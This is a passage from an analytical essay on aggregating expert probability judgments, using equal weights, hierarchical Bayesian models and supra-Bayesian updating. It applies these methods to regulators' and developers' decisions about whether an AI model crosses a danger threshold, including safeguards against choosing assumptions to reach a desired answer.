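| 1 and 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.55 |
| 1 and 1.2 | 0.61 | 0.59 | 0.64 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.86 |

If one expert's spread is twice the other's, 10 questions are enough to capture most of the possible gain. If the spreads differ by only 20%, she needs nearly 30 questions before her estimated weights are expected to beat equal ones. Hemming and colleagues report that studies using the Classical model usually include 10 to 15 questions.

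This assumes that she knows the errors are independent. If she has to estimate the correlations as well, her weights become much less reliable. For n experts with normal, unbiased errors and N past questions, using weights based on all the estimated variances and covariances raises the mean squared error above its smallest possible value by an average fraction of

(n − 1) / (N − n).

With ten questions, the loss is 12.5% for two experts and 50% for four. If the four are equally accurate and independent, she could reduce the 50% loss to roughly 20% by ignoring the covariances, and to zero by using equal weights. For a panel of eight that answered 23 questions, like the nuclear-safety panel whose members often erred together, the loss would be 47%.

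Smith and Wallis's results support the usual advice to ignore covariances when estimating weights. That advice concerns how much each expert counts relative to the others, so a decision maker who follows it should still allow for correlation between the experts when she decides how far to revise her own opinion.

The formula also shows why weighting is harder with a large panel. *Effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking* says that simple averages succeed partly because weighting requires someone to estimate the relative accuracy of many judgments. It suggests that this may be less of a problem when there are only two judgments, a person's own and one adviser's. A decision maker who consults a single expert may therefore have more reason to trust her weights than one who consults ten.

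### What later studies add

*On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* mentions two explanations besides poor estimates. The world may change so that the old weights no longer suit it, or all the forecasts may contain so little information that the best weights are close to equal. Both could apply to AI. As an example of change, a chemist who judged last year's models well may have relied on a weakness that this year's models no longer have.

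Frazier, Covey and colleagues (2023), in *Solving the Forecast Combination Puzzle*, argue that the standard tests partly explain the puzzle. They simulated a case in which the best weight on one of two forecasts was 0.25, and tested whether weights estimated from the data predicted better than equal weights. With fewer than 1,000 observations, the test detected the difference less than half the time. So estimated weights may predict better than equal weights even when a study finds no significant advantage.

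Frazier and colleagues find that, in large samples, error in the estimated weights adds almost nothing to the variability of measured accuracy. This can be reconciled with Claeskens and colleagues because the penalty for a wrong weight depends on the square of its distance from the best one. Small errors therefore reduce accuracy very little, while the large errors that come from short track records reduce it a lot. Both results give a panel with a dozen calibration questions reason to be cautious about estimated weights.

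Frazier and colleagues also find that the puzzle disappears if forecasters choose the weights and fit the models in a single step, instead of fitting each model separately and then combining the results. This works for statistical models because their parameters can adjust to complement one another. It doesn't apply to a panel of people because nobody can refit them.

Recent evidence is mixed. *The Simulacrum* (2026) trained a neural network to combine two common types of time-series forecast, and the network beat an equal-weight average of them in only about 49% to 59% of cases, depending on the dataset. *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) found that a simple correction could make poorly performing optimal-weight forecasts competitive. *Combining predictive distributions for time-to-event outcomes in meteorology* (2025) did not find the puzzle. When it combined forecasts of the first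 hard freeze of the season, equal weights did worse than most other methods, on real data and in simulations.

The weather result shows that equal weights are not always hard to beat, but weather forecasters can compare their predictions with outcomes from many seasons and places. A decision maker judging catastrophic AI hazards has no comparable record, so studies with scarce data are a better guide for her.

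### A Bayesian model tested against equal weights

The most encouraging evidence for a Bayesian method that doesn't use calibration questions comes from Wilson and colleagues, whose hierarchical model treats experts as draws from groups. They first applied it to a study of erosion inside embankment dams, in which seven engineering consultants, two utility engineers and two academics each gave a median and a 90% range for 11 quantities with known answers. Wilson and colleagues grouped the experts by type of job and gave the decision maker a uniform prior over the range the experts considered plausible.

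They compared methods by the log score, which is the average natural logarithm of the probability density that a forecast assigned to the true value. Higher is better. (The formula they print has a minus sign that would reverse this, but their results treat higher scores as better.)

| Forecast | Average log score |
|---|---|
| Hierarchical model | −0.68 |
| Equal weights | −1.70 |
| Best individual expert | −2.78 |
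| Worst individual expert | −8.14 |

The gap of 1.02 between the first two rows means the hierarchical model typically put about 2.8 times as much density on the true value as equal weights did. Both methods did far better than any individual. With only 11 questions, however, one or two very bad misses could account for much of the gap, because a forecast that assigns almost no density to the true value gets a very bad logarithmic score.

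Wilson and colleagues then ran the model, this time without grouping the experts, on 45 studies from the TU Delft database, which cover subjects from aerospace and banking to volcanoes. They estimated a probability of 0.999 that the model has a higher average log score than equal weights, and 0.9999 that it has a higher one than a randomly chosen expert. Against performance weights from the Classical model, the probability was only 0.66. These probabilities are about the average score, so 0.999 doesn't mean that the model scored higher in 99.9% of studies or that its average was much higher.

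The comparison with performance weights is fairer than some earlier ones. Hemming and colleagues cite analyses in which performance weights beat equal weights in 76 of 78 studies, but those analyses scored the weights on the same questions used to set them. Wilson and colleagues left out each question in turn and calculated the performance weights from the others. A method that ignores track records performed about as well as one that depends on them, which is impressive.

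### Why the tests do not settle the question

In the 45 Delft studies, the model used no beliefs about individual experts. Without groups, it treated them all as exchangeable, just as an equal-weight average does. The two methods differed in how they turned the same reports into a distribution, so the results are no evidence about whether a decision maker's beliefs about reliability beat equal weights, or whether anyone can tell which experts deserve more weight.

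The dam study did use one judgment about the experts, since its grouping gave the two academics more influence than they would otherwise have had as two of eleven panel members. One of them happened to be the best individual forecaster, but the other scored −5.97, worse than most of the panel. We can't tell from the overall score how much the grouping helped.

Much of the gain probably came from wider ranges. All 11 dam experts were overconfident, and Wilson and colleagues write that their model tended to produce much wider and much better calibrated intervals. Widening intervals can by itself greatly improve a log score. If a forecaster states a standard deviation of 1 but his errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2, doubling the stated figure raises his expected log score from −2.92 to −2.11 without changing his central estimate. That gain of 0.81 equals most of the gap in the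 dam study.

In *Bayesian hierarchical modelling for structured expert judgement*, Hartley (2020) found the same trade-off with a related model that also corrects for experts' overconfidence. In tests on over twenty studies, the model had higher statistical accuracy than performance weighting, but its distributions were less informative. An equal-weight average with wider ranges would be a fairer comparison, but Wilson and colleagues did not test one. If that average did equally well, the Delft results would be a reason to distrust experts' stated certainty, but not to abandon equal weights.

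Wider ranges are valuable when the question is how large an effect is. When experts give a single probability for an event, there is no range to widen. A decision maker who trusts those probabilities less has to stay closer to her prior, and whether that improves her answer depends on how good the prior was.

Wilson and colleagues illustrated their model for events only with the ten synthetic probabilities of pump failure, so there was no outcome to score. The model gave a 30% chance of failure and equal weights gave 35%. If 30% were exactly right, a test with real outcomes would need about 1,400 similar pumps for the model's expected advantage in log score to be twice its standard error.

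## Using the method to judge whether a danger threshold is crossed

A regulator or developer with a danger threshold has to turn its experts' answers into a probability, then decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. Several methods published in 2025 and 2026 do the first step by averaging the experts' answers, using them as a prior that later data can revise, or both.

### How AI risk modellers use expert answers

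The most detailed method comes from the non-profit SaferAI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) breaks a type of attack down into the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that each step succeeds, and the damage. Experts then estimate how these figures would change if a given benchmark task were the hardest one an AI model could solve. For each figure, they give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies in that range. They answer individually, discuss their answers as a group, and revise them.

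To aggregate the revised answers, a computer fits a distribution to each expert's figures and runs many simulations. In each run it picks one expert at random and takes every figure from that expert. The result is an equal-weight average of what the experts' answers imply about the whole attack, which can differ a lot from averaging each step. Suppose an attack has two steps, and one expert gives each step a 90% chance of success while another gives each 10%. The attack has an 81% chance of success by the first expert's figures and a 1% chance by the second's, so the average is 41%. Averaging step by step would give 50% for each step and only 25% for the attack.

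SaferAI's method therefore keeps each expert's optimism or pessimism consistent across the steps, but it doesn't model how the experts' errors are related. Murray and colleagues hope to limit personal biases by using several experts and a structured protocol, but this would not remove a bias that all the experts share. They use a Bayesian network, a diagram of events linked by conditional probabilities, to model the steps of the attack but not the reliability of the experts.

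Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) also propose a Bayesian network in *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats*. They first combine the experts' answers into one distribution, using an established procedure such as Cooke's, and then use it as a prior, which they update with field data. Each answer can carry a weight based on the expert's confidence, and the weight works like the size of an imaginary dataset.

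For example, suppose the experts put the success rate of one kind of AI-written phishing message at 30%, and a later study finds 2 successes in 20 attempts. If the experts' answer counts as 10 imaginary attempts, 3 of them successful, the updated rate is 5/30, or 17%. If it counts as 100 attempts, the updated rate is 32/120, or 27%. The updated rate can therefore depend heavily on how confident the experts say they are, although Burgman and colleagues found that self-ratings were a poor guide to performance.

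In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) likewise describe expert judgment as a prior to be combined with limited data, such as the results of a new model evaluation. They recommend diverse panels so that individual biases average out.

The Bayesian-network proposal came out in January 2026. Later that year, *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reported on a workshop of 22 experts. It lists expert judgment as one of three types of data for a risk model, alongside experiments and historical records. "Data" here means any input to the model, but a supra-Bayesian would also need a likelihood for the experts' answers.

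The workshop report leaves open how to combine the three types. It also points out that experts use evaluations and past incidents to form their judgments, so a modeller who adds the same evaluations separately would count them twice.

None of these methods gives the decision maker a likelihood for the experts' reports. A single web search found no published AI assessment that uses a supra-Bayesian model, which is only weak evidence that none exists.

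### What the EU asks for

Developers can use the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Its *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) applies to models with systemic risk. Signatories recognise that they will often need at least "the state of the art" in assessing and reducing that risk, unless a less advanced method can conclusively rule it out. According to the law firm BCLP's summary, *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, they also need criteria for acceptable risk and must send the EU's AI Office a report on the model before putting it on the market.

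The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues notes that the Code calls for state-of-the-art risk modelling and estimation but doesn't define either, and that the field has no consensus on what the state of the art is. A developer could therefore argue for either an average or a supra-Bayesian model, and would have to defend the choice on its merits.

### A decision at 25%

The decision maker has to define what counts as crossing the threshold before she can use any probability. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues found that companies' cyber thresholds mostly lack explicit probabilities and often rely on words like "meaningful" and "significant". If two experts interpret "meaningful" differently, their reports may differ even though they agree about what the AI model can do.

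She also has to weigh how bad each possible mistake would be. Suppose that missing a real danger would be three times as bad as a false alarm, and that restricting a dangerous model would prevent the harm. If a false alarm counts as a loss of 1 and the model is dangerous with probability p, leaving it alone has an expected loss of 3p and restricting it has an expected loss of 1 − p. She should restrict it when 3p is greater than 1 − p, or when p is above 25%.

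The invented panel reported 5%, 20%, 30% and 60%, and her prior was 10%. The correlation formula gives her a posterior of 36% if the correlation r between the experts' errors is 0.5, and 24% if r is 0.95. She should restrict the model in the first case but not in the second, even though only r differs. Her decision changes when r is about 0.89.

That cut-off depends on the costs.

| Cost of a missed danger, in false alarms | Restrict above | Correlations at which she restricts |
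|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | below 0.28 |
| 2 | 33% | below 0.56 |
| 3 | 25% | below 0.89 |
| 4 | 20% | any |

With a ratio of 3, she would leave the model alone only if she thought the experts were almost completely redundant. For a catastrophe, a ratio of 3 may be far too low. With a ratio of 10, she should restrict the model at any probability above 9%, so her 10% prior would justify restricting it before she consulted anyone, and the panel could change her decision only by lowering her estimate. Statistics can't supply this ratio. In their January paper, Jackson and colleagues say that society must decide where to draw the line for intolerable risk.

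If she can't choose between two correlations, she can average the posteriors, weighting each by how plausible she finds that correlation after reading the reports. Equal weights on correlations of 0.5 and 0.95 would give her a probability of 30%, so she should restrict the model. A mistake near the threshold also does little harm on average. At 23% or 27%, the better choice reduces her expected loss by less than a tenth of the loss from a false alarm. At 86%, the probability she would reach if the experts were independent, the reduction is more than twice the loss from a false alarm.

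### Whose prior counts

A developer deciding whether to release its model and a regulator deciding whether to allow the release have the same evidence but may start from different priors. Suppose the developer's is 1% and the regulator's is 10%. A third analysis, written for the public, takes the view of Hartley and French's "rational scientist", who knows only what the experts say and starts at 50%.

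With a correlation of 0.5, the regulator found a likelihood ratio of about 5. If all three accept that ratio, the developer ends at 5%, the regulator at 36% and the scientist at 83%. Anyone who started above about 6% would restrict the model, so only the developer would release it.

Each party should use its own prior when making its decision, because it is responsible for the result. A developer whose updated probability is 5% has no reason of its own to hold the model back, but that doesn't oblige the regulator to adopt the developer's prior. The regulator could publish the likelihood ratio and the 6% cut-off along with its decision, so that readers could see whether they disagree with the regulator about the strength of the experts' evidence or about the prior.

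The rational scientist's prior of 50% is a strong claim about a rare danger, even though it seems like a neutral choice between the other two priors. It also depends on how the analyst words the question. Equal probabilities give a 50% chance of danger if the possible outcomes are "dangerous" and "not dangerous", but 67% if they are "chemical danger", "biological danger" and "neither".

Hartley and French justify an uninformative prior by requiring that the experts' judgments contain all the available knowledge. The experts would then have to account for how rarely AI models turn out to be dangerous, and the analyst would have to avoid treating their reports as purely new evidence.

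This kind of analysis is still useful when no single person has to decide. For example, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Noetel, 2026) surveyed 272 experts, who judged each of 24 AI risks more than 5% likely to cause catastrophic outcomes. Many people with different powers and priors will read that result, and no one reader's prior could represent them all.

### When a lower prior gives a higher answer

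The developer might object that it shouldn't use the regulator's likelihood ratio. It too would adopt any one expert's probability if it heard only that expert. So it puts its own 1% prior into the correlation formula, again with a correlation of 0.5. The result is 70%, almost twice the regulator's 36%, although the developer's prior was ten times lower.

The arithmetic is correct. With a correlation of 0.5, the four experts are equivalent to k = 1.6 independent ones. Putting this into the formula for experts to whom she would defer, L0 + k(ȳ − L0), gives

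posterior log-odds = 1.6ȳ − 0.6L0,

so a lower prior produces a higher posterior.

This happens because a decision maker who defers uses her prior both as her own starting point and as the probability she assumes the experts held before they looked at their own evidence. To reach the panel's geometric average of 23%, experts who began at 10% needed only modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 for an average report, while experts who began at 1% needed a ratio of about 30. When the developer defers from a prior of 1%, it is assuming that its experts found this much stronger evidence.

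We can separate the two jobs by writing C for the log-odds from which the experts started:

posterior log-odds = L0 + k(ȳ − C).

The table shows the results for k = 1.6.

| Decision maker's prior | Experts started at 1% | Experts started at 10% | Experts started at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 70% | 5% | 0.1% |
| 10% | 96% | 36% | 1.6% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 83% | 13% |

In each column, a higher prior gives a higher answer. For someone who defers, the answers lie along the diagonal and fall from 70% to 13% as the prior rises, because the experts' assumed starting point rises too.

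The developer therefore has to ask where its 1% came from. Suppose everyone began at 10%, and the developer then ran a test whose result was 11 times as probable for a harmless model as for a dangerous one, which moved its odds of danger from 1:9 to 1:99, or 1%. If the experts did not see the test, they started at 10%, their reports have a likelihood ratio of 5, and the developer should end at 5%. If the experts saw the test before they began their own work, they started at 1% too. Their own work then made them much more worried despite the reassuring test, so the developer should end at 70%.

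If the developer's 1% is only a hunch, the developer can't give such an explanation. It can then ask each expert what probability the shared evidence alone would justify, as Dietrich proposes, and use the answers to estimate C. It shouldn't assume that the experts share its hunch just because it respects them.

### Changing what the experts said

An expert may reasonably complain if he says 60% and the regulator acts as if he had said 30%. Hartley and French mention a debate about whether a decision maker should adjust experts' figures at all. Adjusting them may make the experts less accountable for what they say. But a decision maker who knows the experts are miscalibrated and doesn't adjust their figures may be wilfully ignoring useful information.

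She can meet most of this complaint by publishing every report exactly as the expert gave it and presenting the posterior as her own opinion. The record would then show that D said 60% and why she gave that estimate less weight, so each of them remains answerable for their own judgment.

A result that no expert reported is harder to defend. If all four experts reported 20%, then with a correlation of 0.5 she would arrive at 29% and restrict the model, although every expert was below her 25% threshold. That is the right decision if each expert found separate evidence of danger, but a developer's lawyers would ask her to show this. She should therefore be able to name the evidence that each expert had and the others lacked.

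The log-odds formula also gives extreme reports a lot of influence. If A changed his report from 5% to 0.1%, the arithmetic average would fall only from 29% to 27.5%, but her posterior would fall from 36% to 10%, and she would no longer restrict the model. A panel member with a stake in the release could do this deliberately. She can reduce this risk by using a likelihood that allows for careless or dishonest experts, which gives very extreme reports less weight, or by limiting in advance how much any report can count.

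Hartley and French describe a proposal that avoids combining opinions altogether. The experts would share everything they know, agree on a single body of evidence, and apply Bayes' rule to it item by item, so nobody would have to judge the experts or adjust their answers. But the experts would have to agree on how strong each item is, and a chemist who has watched novices fail for twenty years may find it hard to break that experience down into items.

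### Choosing likelihoods to get the wanted answer

A decision maker who has already read the experts' reports can pick her assumptions to suit the decision she wants. With a correlation of 0.5, her probability is 36%. To justify leaving the model alone, she can raise the correlation to 0.95, or keep it at 0.5 and claim that the experts exaggerate by about 0.3 log-odds, for example by saying 13% when they should say 10%. Either claim could sound plausible in a report, and nobody could disprove it.

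Averaging gives her fewer choices, but she could still use them to get the decision she wants. The panel's arithmetic average is 29% and its geometric average is 23%, so she could choose the formula that suits her. She could also choose the panel, since leaving out D would lower the arithmetic average to 18%. Hartley and French say a critical advantage of pooling is that outsiders can audit it, which is true once the formula and the panel are fixed.

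The best protection is to fix the likelihood before the reports arrive. The decision maker writes down her prior, how bad each outcome would be and her assumptions about the experts, then gives the document to someone who can't change it. She should also work out what she would conclude from several imaginary panels. If four reports of 20% would lead her to 29%, for example, she may realize that she doesn't believe her own assumptions.

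She should keep the document sealed until the experts have answered. If they knew that she planned to subtract one log-odds unit from every report, some might add one to compensate. After several panels they may guess her assumptions anyway, and she would have to revise them.

If she learns something important after the seal is broken, for example that three of the experts had read the same unpublished draft, she should be free to change the correlation, as long as she publishes both answers and the reason for the change. The workshop report by Jackson and colleagues suggests that thresholds registered in advance will probably need simpler, more repeatable models than exploratory research does. This favours a formula with a few stated assumptions over a large model that few outsiders could check.

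A second safeguard is to publish the answers under several likelihoods. The next table varies the correlation and the panel's assumed bias while keeping her prior at 10%. An expert with an upward bias of 0.5 log-odds would report about 15% when 10% was right.

| Correlation | Panel biased downwards by 0.5 | No bias | Panel biased upwards by 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 83% | 58% | 28% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 36% | 20% |
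| 0.8 | 39% | 27% | 17% |
| 0.95 | 35% | 24% | 16% |

In this table, the case for restricting the model holds at every correlation if the experts understate the danger, but mostly fails if they exaggerate it even slightly. Critics can therefore focus on bias, where evidence such as Parry and colleagues' comparison of forecasts with a laboratory trial might help. The decision maker should also choose the rows and columns in advance, because a badly chosen range can hide the assumptions that matter.

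A table like this can be embarrassing because it shows how little the panel has settled. The workshop report also warns that sensitivity analysis may sometimes reveal very unstable results. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) argues that policymakers don't have to ask experts only for probabilities. An unstable table is a good reason to ask the experts what they saw instead.

According to *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, a forum post about lessons from the nuclear industry, a 1975 study of reactor accidents drew intense criticism, and the US regulator partially rejected its findings four years later. But because the study had made its assumptions explicit, reviewers could criticise particular data sources and modelling choices. A supra-Bayesian assessment with published likelihoods would have the same advantage over an official's statement that she weighed the experts' views.

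The third safeguard is to show the plain average alongside the posterior. Readers can check the average themselves, and the gap between the two shows how much the decision maker's own assumptions contributed. If the two fall on opposite sides of the threshold, she should explain which assumption is responsible. She has to say beforehand which average she will show, because for this panel the arithmetic and geometric averages lead to different decisions.

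### A developer with a stake in the result

These safeguards work less well if the person who writes the sealed document wants a particular answer. A developer could assume, before any expert gives an estimate, that the experts' errors are highly correlated and their estimates are biased well upward, and then follow its own rules exactly. It could also treat a delayed release as being as bad as a missed danger, which would raise its cutoff from 25% to 50%. The workshop report says developers have strong commercial and geopolitical reasons to present their systems' risks conservatively.

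Touzet and colleagues outline one way to divide the work, in which developers model the risks, independent experts audit the models, and regulators compare the results with limits set in advance. With a panel of experts, the auditor could sensibly set the likelihoods, because it can question the experts about what they have read and has less to gain from the answer. The regulator would supply the prior and the losses. Workshop participants said that the auditor also shouldn't sell services to the developer, and the report proposes research into assigning evaluators at random.

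The developer would still control much of the evidence that the experts see. The workshop's participants worried that developers might highlight good results and leave out failures, and a decision maker can include this possibility in her likelihood. In the earlier example, a dangerous AI model passes the test 80% of the time and a harmless one 20%. If the developer runs the test once and has to publish the result, a failure lowers the decision maker's probability of danger from 10% to 2.7%. If the developer instead runs three independent versions and publishes one result, choosing a failure if there is one, it will have a failure to publish 49% of the time if the model is dangerous and 99% if it is harmless. The likelihood ratio is then about 0.49, so the same published failure lowers her probability only to 5.2%.
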